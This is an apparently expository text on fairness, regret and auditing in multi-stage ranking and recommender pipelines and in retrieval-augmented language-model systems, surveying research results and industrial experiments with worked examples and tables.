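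Two fair stages can form an unfair pipeline if they judge people by different qualifications. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people who can do the job. Of these, 90 in A but only 60 in B have a good résumé, because fewer people in B had help writing one. The first stage interviews everyone with a good résumé, and the second hires every interviewee who can do the job. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet the company hires 90 people from A and 60 from B.

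A later stage cannot always make up for this. Bower and colleagues point out that if an employer interviews only one or two people from a minority in the first stage, it can hire at most those one or two in the second.

### Equal chances, unequal teams

When the effects of stages multiply in this way, the pipeline's overall gap can be predicted from the gap at each stage. But *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves that two stages can each have no gap and still form a pipeline that is as unfair as possible.

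In a numerical version of their example, a company divides 40 applicants into ten fixed teams of four and picks one team at random for a project. It then gives every member of that team the same score, which is 1 for team 1 and 0 for any other team. Ana is on team 1 and Ben, who is equally qualified, is on team 2.

| Comparison | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company picks them | 1/10 | 1/10 |
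| Difference in score from their own teammates | 0 | 0 |
| Score when the company picks them | 1 | 0 |
| Average score over all draws | 1/10 | 0 |

An auditor who checks the first stage finds that all 40 people have the same chance. An auditor who checks the second stage finds that people scored together always get the same score. Ana and Ben never appear together, so this check never compares them, however many projects the auditor examines. An integration audit, which examines how stages work together, would have to compare people across teams.

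The same thing can happen in a less artificial case, when a company promotes the best performer on each team. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that nearly always puts minority candidates on a team with a more qualified majority candidate. The company may do this to block their promotion or to give each of them a mentor. Either way, the minority candidates are less likely to be promoted, even though the company hired them fairly and promoted the best person on the team.

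In search, too, whether a page gets through the health assistant's reranker depends on the other 99 candidates. Even if two equally good pages reach the reranker equally often, one may usually be ranked against stronger candidates.

### All applicants, or only those selected

Whether an auditor judges a pipeline fair can depend on whom they include. They can count everyone, giving a score of 0 to people the first stage rejected, or compare scores only among the people it selected.

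Suppose Ana and Ben are similar but not equal, at a distance of 0.1. Over all applicants, their average scores are 0.1 and 0. This gap is within the limit of 0.1, so the pipeline passes. Among those selected, their scores are 1 and 0, a gap ten times the limit. If two people each have a chance $p$ of selection, counting all applicants multiplies the gap in their later scores by $p$. The more selective the first stage is, the more unfairness at the second stage can pass the test.

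Dwork and colleagues illustrate the difference with a job offer that states the chance of promotion after a year. Two similar applicants may be equally likely to get an offer, but if one offer states a 90% chance and the other 10%, they won't regard the offers as equal. The researchers suggest comparing only selected people when the second outcome comes long after the first, as with promotions. Comparing all applicants may suit a résumé screen followed immediately by interviews, where only the final result matters.

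Comparing averages can also hide a difference. Suppose one employee always gets an offer with a 70% chance of promotion. An equally qualified colleague gets a guaranteed promotion in 70% of offers and no chance of one in the rest. Both have the same average chance of promotion, but only the second knows from the start whether it will happen. To detect such differences, Dwork and colleagues define a distance between whole distributions of scores. This distance is small only if most of the probability in one distribution lies close to the probability in the other.

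### Designing for stages that do not exist yet

Testing the whole pipeline as one unit would reveal the gap between Ana and Ben if they were equally qualified, but Dwork and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for three reasons. It doesn't guide the designers of a single stage. It can miss the problems just described, which depend on whom the test includes and on how scores vary around their average. It also commits the company to one complete design, although employers often have to change how they pay people, and a manager who sets bonuses may not know that software screened the résumés.

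Their remedy is to design the first stage so that it stays fair in combination with every scoring rule in a stated family. The selection is $\alpha$-robust if, for every rule in the family and every two people $u$ and $v$, the distance between their outcomes is at most $\alpha D(u,v)$. The designers do not need a list of the rules. They need to know only how differently any permitted rule $f$ could treat person $u$ on team $C_1$ and person $v$ on team $C_2$:

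$$\delta\big((C_1,u),(C_2,v)\big) = \sup_{f}\,|f(C_1,u) - f(C_2,v)|.$$

An overestimate of $\delta$ is safe but restricts the selection more. The designers group the situations that every permitted rule treats alike, then ensure that similar people have similar chances of ending up in each group. The main theorem is that this is enough for robustness.

One useful family contains the rules under which replacing a team member with a similar person gives the newcomer a similar score. The fixed teams are not robust to this family, because Ben never works with Ana's three teammates and so never gets the score he would have had in her place. The following selection method is robust under mild conditions:

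1. Give every applicant a weight between 0 and 1, with similar weights for similar people.
2. For each applicant, flip a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the weight.
3. If at least four applicants get heads, pick four of them at random. Otherwise, start again.

Equally qualified people have the same weight, so Ana and Ben are equally likely to join any given three colleagues. Every rule in the family therefore gives them the same distribution of scores.

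This protection has limits. For some families of scoring rules, no robust selection exists, although any fair selection is robust if the rules ignore the rest of the team. The company also has to choose its scoring rule without looking at who is on the team, so it can't switch to equal bonuses to avoid giving the largest one to someone it dislikes. For simplicity, the proofs assume that both stages use the same distance between people, but a company may want different skills in a team member and a manager.

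### Unfair parts can form a fair whole

In the example with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, two biased stages could also produce an unbiased result. Suppose qualified minority applicants have three times the majority's chance of an interview but, once interviewed, only a third of the majority's chance of a job. On average, the company hires 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, which is 2% of each group. An audit of either stage alone would still find a large bias.

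Dwork and Ilvento show that parts that seem unfair can form a fair system if the designers combine them carefully. They conclude that testing single components, without understanding the whole system, is not enough to judge whether the system is fair.

They also prove that fair components can interfere when they compete for the same place. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. An employer bids on each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5. A grocery service bids on the first with probability 0.8 and on the second with probability 0.2, because the first is more interested in its products. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ and the second with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, even though neither advertiser treated anyone unfairly for its own purpose.

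The problem can arise whichever advertiser wins. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks on which people differ, there are fair classifiers that become unfair in competition under any tie-breaking rule. Their simplest solution is to choose the advertiser at random before either one considers the person. With equal odds, each person would see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.25. However, the space would sometimes stay empty even though the other advertiser would have paid for it.

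### When fixing each component works

These results describe the worst case. Wang, Thain and colleagues asked how often fairness carries over in practice in *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2021). They studied recommenders that multiply the scores of several models, starting with a set of four books.

| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
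| Predicted chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating if clicked | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking the books by either prediction alone gives the top two places to one author from each group. If they are ranked by the product of the two predictions, both places go to white authors, because the non-white authors' books each have one high and one low score, while the white authors' books each have two moderate scores.

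Fairness does carry over if, within each group, the logarithms of the scores and their sums have symmetric distributions. The median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So if both groups have the same median on each component, they also have the same median on the product.

Real scores may not meet this condition, so Wang and colleagues devised a test that needs no retraining. The test adjusts one component's scores until the two groups have matching distributions, recomputes the ranking and measures the gap that remains. They applied it to a large production recommender with one model that predicts clicks and two that predict satisfaction. They measured how often the system ranked an item that a user clicked above an unclicked item from the other group. This happened 59% of the time when the clicked item came from group A and 74% when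 it came from group B, a gap of about 15 points.

Adjusting a single component left a gap of 7 to 13 points, while adjusting all three left about 2. Retraining with a fairness penalty gave similar results. A penalty on one model left a gap of 7 to 9 points, while a separate penalty on each model reduced it to 1.3. Teams that own different models can therefore narrow the gap substantially without joint training, as long as every team takes part.

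The repair method also affects accuracy. Two of the three ways of adjusting all the scores closed the gap partly by lowering the ranking's accuracy for group B from 74% to about 65%. The third left group B's accuracy unchanged and raised group A's to 76%.

In this recommender, most components were correlated, which makes the conditions for fairness easier to meet. In artificial data where two components were negatively correlated for one group, matching both still left almost half of the original gap. A lighter correction, which only equalised means and standard deviations, worked worse when applied to both components than to either one alone. All three models scored the same items, so none of these tests covers a pipeline where one stage removes candidates before the next.

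### Guarantees for the first stage

When the first stage removes candidates, the recall ceiling applies to each group separately. If a shop's retriever rarely picks relevant products from small businesses, the ranker receives a set that *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang and Joachims, 2022) calls irrecoverably unfair.

They solve this with a separate cutoff for each group, just large enough for the retriever to pass on a chosen number of relevant items on average. The average is unknown, so they estimate it from clicks, with the usual correction for items users rarely saw, and calculate a lower confidence bound for every possible cutoff. They offer two ways to choose the cutoff.

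The union rule divides the permitted risk of error among all the cutoffs. With a total risk of 10% and a maximum of 50 items, each of the 49 smaller cutoffs gets about 0.2%. The rule picks the smallest cutoff whose lower bound reaches the target.

The monotone rule allows the full 10% chance of error at each cutoff, but accepts a cutoff only if the lower bound also reaches the target at every larger cutoff below the maximum. This is safe because passing on more items can never reduce the number of relevant items passed on. Let $t^*$ be the smallest cutoff that is truly sufficient. The rule can choose a smaller cutoff only if the lower bound at $t^* - 1$ reaches the target even though the true average does not, which happens at most 10% of the time.

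Wang and Joachims tested the rules with simulated clicks on a Microsoft dataset of 30,000 search queries, treating pages with no recorded clicks as the disadvantaged group. As they made the relevance model less accurate for this group, only the union and monotone rules passed on enough relevant pages every time. Both did this by passing on more pages from the group, though the monotone rule needed fewer than the union rule. Under these two rules, when the model is poor or data is missing, the company uses more computing time at the next stage and the group doesn't lose its places. The company therefore has a reason to improve both the model and the data.

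The guarantee covers only what the ranker receives, so an unfair ranker can still discard the extra pages. It also holds only if every item the rules consider had some chance of being seen. The company itself sets the target for each group.

### Tests on retrieval and language models

Researchers have recently looked for the same effects in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents that a retriever supplies. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked four small open models from 2024 to choose between a man and a woman who both fit a question, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for an influential philosopher. A score of −1 means a model always chose the man, +1 means it always chose the woman, and a refusal counts as 0. The retriever alone scored −0.80, partly because the collection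 contained more text about men.

| Model | Score alone | Refusals alone | Score with one document | Refusals with one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.07 | 0% | −0.80 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.26 | 0% | −0.79 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.03 | 97% | −0.67 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 100% | −0.78 | 1% |

Llama was nearly balanced by itself but took on the retriever's full bias. Gemma and Mistral seemed balanced because they hardly ever answered. Gemma refused 97% of the time and scored −0.03, which means it chose the man every time it answered. Counting only its answers would have given it the worst possible score. On political questions, where the documents were balanced, retrieval instead reduced Llama's lean towards liberal answers from −0.72 to −0.30.

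Sometimes a system needs a biased retriever to give balanced answers. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) trained retrievers with many degrees of bias and connected them to six language models. With Llama 3.1 405B, the system favoured men by 0.64 on questions about famous people. It became balanced only with a retriever that favoured women by 0.32. An audit of that retriever alone would have flagged its bias, even though that bias balanced the system's answers.

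Such a correction may not transfer to another system. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports unfairness scores for a filter meant to make retrieved documents fairer. With the small model Llama 3.2 1B, the filter cut unfairness from 0.43 to 0.06 with one retriever but raised it from 0.17 to 0.23 with another.

Auditors can sometimes predict these interactions. Zhao and colleagues varied which group the document at each position favoured, then fitted a weight for each position. The weighted sum predicted the system's bias well in most settings, but poorly for Gemma on gender questions with five documents, perhaps because Gemma often refused to answer. The weights differed between models, so a company that replaces its generator has to measure them again.

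Fairness to sources can also change between stages. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, randomised the order of retrieved items so that equally useful ones had similar chances of reaching the generator. Across twelve systems and seven tasks, the answers usually drew on sources more evenly as a result, often with no loss of quality. But when many items were only slightly useful, the generator tended to rely on a few of the best, which brought back some of the inequality.

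Systems in which several models debate a decision show similar effects. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), three models with bias scores of at most 0.115 formed a system that scored above 0.13, while another combination was less biased than any of its members. The increase in the first system is small, but *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that biased prompts caused shifts in the outcomes of three pipelines that the agents' separate behaviour did not explain.

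## Experiments on training ranking stages towards a shared goal

The proofs about regret and fairness show what can go wrong when builders design each stage separately. Since about 2019, engineers of large recommender and advertising systems have tried to avoid some of these problems by training the stages towards a shared goal. Nearly all of them wanted more engagement or revenue, but their experiments also give an idea of how much worse a system performs in practice when its stages have separate objectives.

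### Two faults in the industrial cascade

Kuaishou's advertising system has four stages. Matching picks a subset of the ad inventory, pre-ranking scores those ads with a small model, ranking scores the remaining ads with a larger one, and mix-ranking decides which ads users see. In *Full Stage Learning to Rank*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a video recommender with five stages, which pass on 6,000, 3,000, 500, 120 and finally 10 items. They note that each team controls only the data at its own stage.

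One fault engineers report in such systems is that the stages have different targets. The matching stage may learn to reproduce the order in which a later stage ranks items, while the ranking stage learns to predict clicks or viewing time. According to Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), hundreds of competing goals from users, creators and the platform enter at various stages.

Ranking stages can disagree even when they seem to share a target. In an example from *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage* (Gu and Sheng, 2022), both stages multiply an advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a click.

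| Ad | Bid | Click chance, pre-ranking | Score, pre-ranking | Click chance, ranking | Score, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Both models put the ads in the same order by click chance, and the bids and the formula are the same, yet the final orders are opposite. If pre-ranking sends only two ads to the ranking stage, it drops ad 3, which the ranking stage would have put first.

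The other fault is selection bias, which arises when a stage learns from items unlike those it handles in use. A pre-ranking model usually learns from ads that users saw, but it has to score thousands that they never see. In the advertising system of a large Chinese online shop, Gu and Sheng found that the pre-ranking and ranking models' scores had similar ranges for ads that users had seen, but quite different ranges for the full set of candidates.

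Engineers can add unseen items to the training data as negative examples, but some of these may be good items that later stages removed. Zheng and colleagues checked this by taking videos from each stage of earlier requests and showing them directly to the users who had made those requests. Users clicked on 29% of the videos from the first stage and 56% of those from the last. The cascade picks out videos that people like, but a training set that labels every unseen video as unwanted will often be wrong.

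### Making an early stage agree with the next

Gu and Sheng measure agreement with a ranking consistency score. For request number $i$ out of $n$, let $W_i$ be the few items that the ranking models would choose if they could score every pre-ranking candidate, and let $P_i$ be the items that pre-ranking passes on. The score is the average share of $W_i$ that survives:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|W_i \cap P_i|}{|W_i|}.$$

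The live system does not have time to run the ranking models on every candidate, so Gu and Sheng sent a copy of each request to a simulator that could do so.

They then trained the pre-ranking model to copy the ranking model's click predictions. The loss was the average squared difference between the two models' raw outputs, and the training data included ads that reached the ranking stage but not the user. Consistency rose from 64.1% to 79.7%. In a live test, the click rate rose by 6.7% and revenue per thousand ad views by 5.5%. Across the five pre-ranking models they tried, higher consistency always went with higher revenue.

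The score can also help locate the source of a disagreement between stages. When Gu and Sheng gave pre-ranking the ranking stage's click model, consistency rose from 64.1% to 95.6%. When they instead gave pre-ranking the ranking stage's bids, which the platform adjusts, consistency rose to 85.9%. The two gains, 31.5 and 21.8 points, add up to more than the 35.9 points missing at the start, so an auditor cannot treat them as separate shares of the disagreement.

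Two stages can agree and both be wrong. The score treats the ranking models' choice as ideal, so if they overrate sensational ads, a pre-ranking model that copies them perfectly scores 100% and supplies more such ads. The rise in revenue suggests that the ranking model was worth copying for revenue, but revenue does not measure whether the ads were honest or useful. Gu and Sheng warn that consistency may favour items that users already see often, and recommend some deliberate exploration.

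Good ranking also doesn't guarantee agreement between stages, nor does training both stages. Kong and colleagues tested several methods on RecFlow, a public dataset with records from every stage of a real recommender. One method ranked items competitively but had the lowest agreement between stages. Another trained both stages without aligning them and reached a rank correlation of 0.48 between the stages, where 1 means identical order. A method that trained only pre-ranking, but aligned it with the ranking stage, reached 0.52. Kong and colleagues trained both stages with an explicit alignment term and reached 0.60.

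### Training on what finally reaches users

An early stage can instead learn from what happens at the end of the cascade. Zheng and colleagues argue that the value of passing on an item is $p \times r$, where $p$ is the chance that the later stages keep it and $r$ is the chance that the user likes it. Choosing items by $r$ alone can therefore give worse results, because the later stages may discard those items.

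In their example, a stage must pass on three of four items to a final stage, which shows the one it scores highest.

| Item | Final stage's score | User's interest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

If the stage sends the items that the user likes most, A, B and C, the final stage shows C, which is nearly worthless. If it sends A, B and D, the final stage shows B. The best policy is therefore to send D, the worst item, instead of C, because the final stage overrates C.

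The method Zheng and colleagues actually train would not find this solution. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume that an item's chance of survival does not depend on the other candidates. The method then scores each item separately and still ranks C above D.

Full Stage Learning to Rank (FS-LTR) labels each item by how far it got through the ranking stages. Random items from the collection get the lowest label, items that passed more stages get higher labels, and items that users saw and liked get the highest. The retriever learns to reproduce this order with a standard ranking loss, which penalises pairs of items in the wrong order.

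Zheng and colleagues first tested it on KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 users' reactions to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so they knew how users reacted even to videos that a simulated cascade removed. The retriever's top 50 contained a suitable video in 40.8% of cases, against 38.6% for RankFlow, a 2022 method that trains each stage on the items passed on by the stage before it and the predictions of the stage after it. Without items from intermediate stages in the training data, their method's figure fell to 35.5%. In a six-day live test with over 20 million users in the treatment group, time in the app rose by 0.12% and comments by 1.08%.

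The labels reduce selection bias because the training data now cover every stage. However, the retriever can also learn the later stages' preferences, as it can with the method of Ma and colleagues.

### Keeping the right items without ordering them

Suppose a stage passes 30 of 40 items to the next stage, and ten of the 40 belong in the final selection. If it ranks those ten in places 21 to 30, its NDCG is poor, but the next stage still receives all ten and can reorder them. A loss that penalises every wrongly ordered pair therefore uses part of a small model's limited capacity on an order that the next stage will discard.

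Wang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Neural Ranking Framework* (ARF), therefore trained Kuaishou's pre-ranking stage mainly for recall. The labels came from the ranking stage, so ARF too treated that stage as correct. Membership of the top 30, like NDCG, changes in jumps, so ARF uses a smooth version of sorting that gives each item a probability of occupying each place. The sum of an item's probabilities for the first 30 places approximates its chance of surviving, and the loss is roughly the negative logarithm of this chance for the items that should survive. A second loss, with a learned weight, rewards getting the complete order right, because a model with easy data may have capacity to spare.

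On the harder of two datasets from Kuaishou's advertising system, ARF reached 91.7% recall, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier method. Training with the recall loss alone gave 91.0%. In a 15-day live test on 10% of traffic, ARF raised revenue by 1.5% and conversions, such as purchases, by 2.3% compared with a ranking loss that concentrates on the top of the list.

### Training the cascade as one network

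LCRON applies the same argument to several stages at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, start from the probability that an item survives the whole cascade. If $p_1$ is its chance of making the retriever's cutoff and $p_2$ its chance of making the ranker's, they approximate its overall chance by $p_1 p_2$. This is a lower bound, because an item has fewer competitors at the ranker once the retriever has removed some of them. The loss for an item is then

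$$-\ln(p_1 p_2) \;\text{ if it belongs in the final selection}, \qquad -\ln(1 - p_1 p_2) \;\text{ if it does not}.$$

For a right item, the loss splits into $-\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$, so each stage lowers it by ranking the item higher, whatever the other stage does. The stages affect each other through the wrong items. The loss for a wrong item rises with the retriever's $p_1$ at the rate $p_2/(1 - p_1p_2)$. If $p_1 = 0.5$, this rate is about 1.64 when the ranker is likely to keep the item ($p_2 = 0.9$) and 0.11 when it is not ($p_2 = 0.1$). The gradient that trains the retriever to drop a bad item is therefore about 16 times as large when the ranker overrates the item as when the ranker would remove it anyway. The retriever learns to compensate for the ranker's mistakes, which it could not do if it only copied the ranker.

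This loss provides little training signal for the right items early in training, when every stage may score them low. LCRON therefore adds a separate recall loss for each stage, which also pushes the stages towards agreement.

The researchers compared the methods on six million RecFlow requests, each with 40 items, of which ten were correct. The retriever kept 30 items, and the ranker kept 20 of those. The table gives the share of correct items that survived both stages, and the share that each model would have kept if it had scored all 40 items itself.

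| Training method | Both stages | Ranker alone | Retriever alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 85.4% | 84.1% | 97.1% |
| ICC (2019), which combines the stages' scores | 81.3% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
| RankFlow | 86.5% | 86.3% | 96.6% |
| FS-LTR with a simple pairwise loss | 78.8% | 79.1% | 93.2% |
| FS-LTR with a loss weighted towards top places | 86.7% | 86.6% | 96.9% |
| ARF | 86.1% | 86.2% | 96.3% |
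| LCRON | 87.3% | 87.3% | 97.0% |

LCRON kept the most correct items, but two methods that take the whole cascade into account did worse than training the stages separately. FS-LTR's result varied by eight points depending on the loss, even with the same items and labels. Hron and colleagues proved that a retriever can fail whether it trains on all items or only its own items. These results suggest that the form of the loss can matter as much as the choice of items.

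Separate training produced the best retriever but only the fifth-best system. Its ranker had learned only from items that reached the ranking stage, and it did better when the retriever first removed some of the items that had not. With LCRON, the retriever made almost no difference to recall. The retriever's task in this test was also much easier than discarding most of an inventory, since it discarded only 10 of 40 items.

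In a three-stage version, LCRON again had the highest overall recall, at 73.9% compared with 73.2% for the better form of FS-LTR. But its NDCG was lower at every stage, for example 0.58 compared with 0.63 at the retriever. An auditor comparing the two systems stage by stage on this common measure would have concluded that all three of LCRON's stages were worse.

On Kuaishou's advertising system, LCRON raised revenue by 4.1% and conversions by 1.6% over the better version of FS-LTR in a 15-day test that gave each method 10% of traffic. However, the "one network" covered only matching and pre-ranking, and training treated the items that passed the ranking stage as correct. Training could therefore teach the first two stages to find items that the ranking stage would pass, but it could not check whether the ranking stage passed the right items.

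Oosterhuis and colleagues left the individual models unchanged and trained only their document-selection policy and the formula that combines the scores. Their loss is

$$\alpha \times \text{ranking loss} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{expected number of language-model calls},$$

so $\alpha$ states how much quality the owner will give up to save computing time. Comparing every ordered pair among 1,000 documents takes 999,000 calls, and the learned systems came close to the same NDCG with a fraction of them. This also worked without relevance labels, when the system learned to reproduce the ranking from the full set of comparisons. In that case it can learn the language model's errors too, as with any method that uses one ranker to teach another.

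A cascade can also be improved without joint training. *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026) combines separately trained rerankers and reports better and faster reranking. It also introduces two measures: the share of a reference system's misses that a new cascade repairs, and the share of the reference system's successes that the cascade breaks. If the reference system finds the evidence for 800 of 1,000 questions, a cascade that repairs half of the misses and breaks 5% of the successes finds it for 860. The average shows the net gain of 60 questions but not the 40 for which only the reference system finds the evidence.

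### Replacing the cascade with one model

A company can avoid any problems that separate stages cause by replacing them with a single model. *OneRec* (2025) proposed a generative model for this purpose at Kuaishou. Until then, generative models had served only as retrievers, because they were less accurate than a well-designed cascade.

OneRec gives each video a short code with three parts, ordered from coarse to fine, so that similar videos have similar codes. One part of the model processes the user's history, and another generates the codes of videos to recommend, much as a language model generates words. The model first learns to predict the codes of videos in the training data. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it towards outputs that a reward system scores highly, so objectives now enter mainly through the reward system.

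According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, the model handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's two main apps. Time spent in the apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and operating costs were 10.6% of the old pipeline's. Much of the saving came from moving and storing less data, tasks that had taken more than half of the resources for serving requests.

Later papers tested similar models. Shopee's *UniRec* (2026), unrelated to Kuaishou's model of the same name, replaced a multi-stage recommender in an online shop. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) replaced three separately trained models with one. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested a model called HERO on the homepage of the Chinese wholesale site 1688.

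| Model | Compared with | Value of goods sold | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopee's UniRec | Multi-stage recommender | +5.6% | Response time of 110 instead of 266 milliseconds |
| OneTrans-V2 | Cascade of three models | +9.7% per user | 3.2 times as many requests on the same hardware |
| HERO | Traditional recommender | +25.3% | Sales 3.4% above those of an earlier generative model |

These are large gains for mature systems, but each replacement also changed the architecture, so the gains don't show how much a shared objective contributed. OneRec used ten times the computation of the earlier recommendation model, and OneTrans-V2 used more computation per request than its cascade. To isolate the effect of the objective, a company would have to train a cascade and a single model of similar size on the same data and rewards.

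*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Kuaishou, argues that merging everything also has a drawback, because an update for one objective changes the calculations that the others rely on when they all share one generator. Its system keeps a shared model but adds a small separate module for each objective. In production, the objectives are watch time, sharing and the promotion of new content. Training for one objective cannot change the shared model or the other modules, and each module has a quota of the candidate list.

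With 512 candidates, this version found 1.7% to 5.6% more of the relevant items than the single-generator model, depending on the measure. In a live test, time in the app rose by 0.37% and the measure for new content rose by 2.09%. So one of the companies that did most to merge the stages has since found it worthwhile to separate the objectives again, at least when choosing candidates.

### Local rewards for language-model systems

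Engineers can't train most language-model systems end to end, so *Optimas* learns a reward for each component from the results of the whole system. Let $r_k$ be the local reward for component $k$, and $R$ the global reward, such as the accuracy of the final answer. The two are aligned if, for every input $x_k$ to the component and any two possible outputs $y^+$ and $y^-$,

$$r_k(x_k, y^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^-].$$

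If one output gets a higher local reward than another, it must also lead to a final result that is at least as good on average, given how the downstream components currently behave.

The researchers estimate these averages by running the rest of the system:

1. They run the system up to component $k$ and sample two different outputs from it.
2. For each output, they run the downstream components several times, keep everything else fixed, and average the global reward.
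3. They label the output with the higher average as the better one.
4. They train a language model to give the better output a higher score, using the loss $-\ln \sigma\big(r_k(x_k, y^+) - r_k(x_k, y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability.

*Optimas* can then improve each component in a way that suits it, such as choosing the prompt with the highest average local reward or retraining a model with reinforcement learning. Changing one component can make the other local rewards inaccurate, so *Optimas* updates them with new comparisons. It keeps a change only if the global reward also rises on a small validation set.

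The researchers tested it on five systems. The last column shows how often the local rewards picked the output with the better expected result.

| Task | Before | After | Local rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (accuracy) | 21.2% | 24.2% | 84.9% |
| Medical questions (accuracy) | 57.5% | 69.1% | 65.3% |
| Biomedical search (mean reciprocal rank) | 40.7% | 50.5% | 76.6% |
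| Multi-step questions (F1) | 33.8% | 50.5% | 72.4% |
| Code generation (pass rate) | 36.7% | 38.9% | 90.6% |

All five systems improved, and with a similar number of system runs they averaged 11.9% better results than the best competing method. The local rewards were right 78% of the time on average, but only about two-thirds of the time on medical questions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did no better than chance at judging the outputs from 20 examples. Because the learned rewards often fell short of the definition, the check on the validation set was an important safeguard.

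Under the assumptions of its convergence proof, *Optimas* reaches a point where no change to a single component would help, but changing two together still might. This matters for audits because if the health assistant needs both a larger cutoff and a better reranker, and either change alone makes answers worse, the method can stop before it finds the combination.

A well-aligned local reward also inherits any fault in the global one. The system for multi-step questions used F1, which here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Extra words lower the score, so the local reward came to favour short answers, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited their length. Short answers suit a quiz question with a two-word answer, but in the health assistant the same reward could teach the generator to leave out the kidney warning, even if every local reward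 agreed with the system's stated goal.

### What remains for an auditor to inspect

When stages are trained separately, each has its own labels and loss, which an auditor can compare with what the company says the stage is for. With LCRON, the stages still produce separate lists, but the retriever's training depends on the ranker's behaviour. If the retriever drops a hospital page, the auditor needs to know which ranker it was trained with and whether that ranker overrated or underrated such pages. A useful trace therefore includes old versions of the models.

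If a single generative recommender leaves no intermediate lists, the auditor has to examine its reward system and training data instead. Multi-Decoder OneRec provides some of this missing evidence because its quotas record how many candidate places each objective gets. *Optimas* leaves a separate reward model for each component it optimises, which an auditor can test. The auditor could add the kidney warning to an otherwise identical answer and see whether the local reward goes up or down.

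## Experiments that repair or replace one component

A repair test changes one stage's output inside the whole system and, unlike the division of regret, can show how much of a loss a correction would recover. Adding the kidney warning to one answer and checking the local reward tests only a single part on its own.

The test has four steps:

1. Run the system on a sample of requests, and have people rate the final results.
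2. Choose one stage, and have people correct its output for each request.
3. Replace the original output with the corrected one, and run the later stages again.
4. Have people rate the new results in the same way, and compare the ratings.

To repair two stages, the auditor corrects the earlier one first, because that correction changes the input to the later one. In the health assistant, a pharmacist could pick the best five of the retriever's 100 pages by hand. If the new answer contains the kidney warning, the reranker's choice of pages had kept it out. If the warning is still missing, either none of the 100 pages contains it or the generator leaves it out even when given good pages. The pharmacist can tell which by reading the pages.

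### A captioning system repaired by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed this method on a system that writes captions for photographs. Earlier researchers had replaced single parts of vision systems with human answers, but mainly to measure the faults of the current parts, not to compare possible improvements.

The captioning system has three separately trained parts. A detector lists the objects and activities it recognises in the photograph, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns these words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

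Crowd workers rated the captions of 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% satisfactory. In other tasks, workers corrected each component's output by adding and removing words in the detector's lists, striking out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and choosing the best of the reranker's top ten.

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Cost of corrections (US dollars) |
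|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 1,600 |

The designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but the test showed the opposite. Correcting the language model cost the most and helped the least, because most captions with language mistakes had other faults too. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten candidates, so even a perfect reranker could not have raised the share of satisfactory captions much above 80%.

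The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by repairing everything, so on average the repairs had little effect on one another's gains. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists, however, lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 points, to 57.1%. With 1,000 photographs, a drop that small could be chance, but one example shows how a correction can do harm.

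The photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly included "computer" in its word list. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model assigns higher probability to word sequences that are common in its training captions, so it gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. An auditor who looked only at the final caption would have blamed the correction, although the remaining fault was in the language model.

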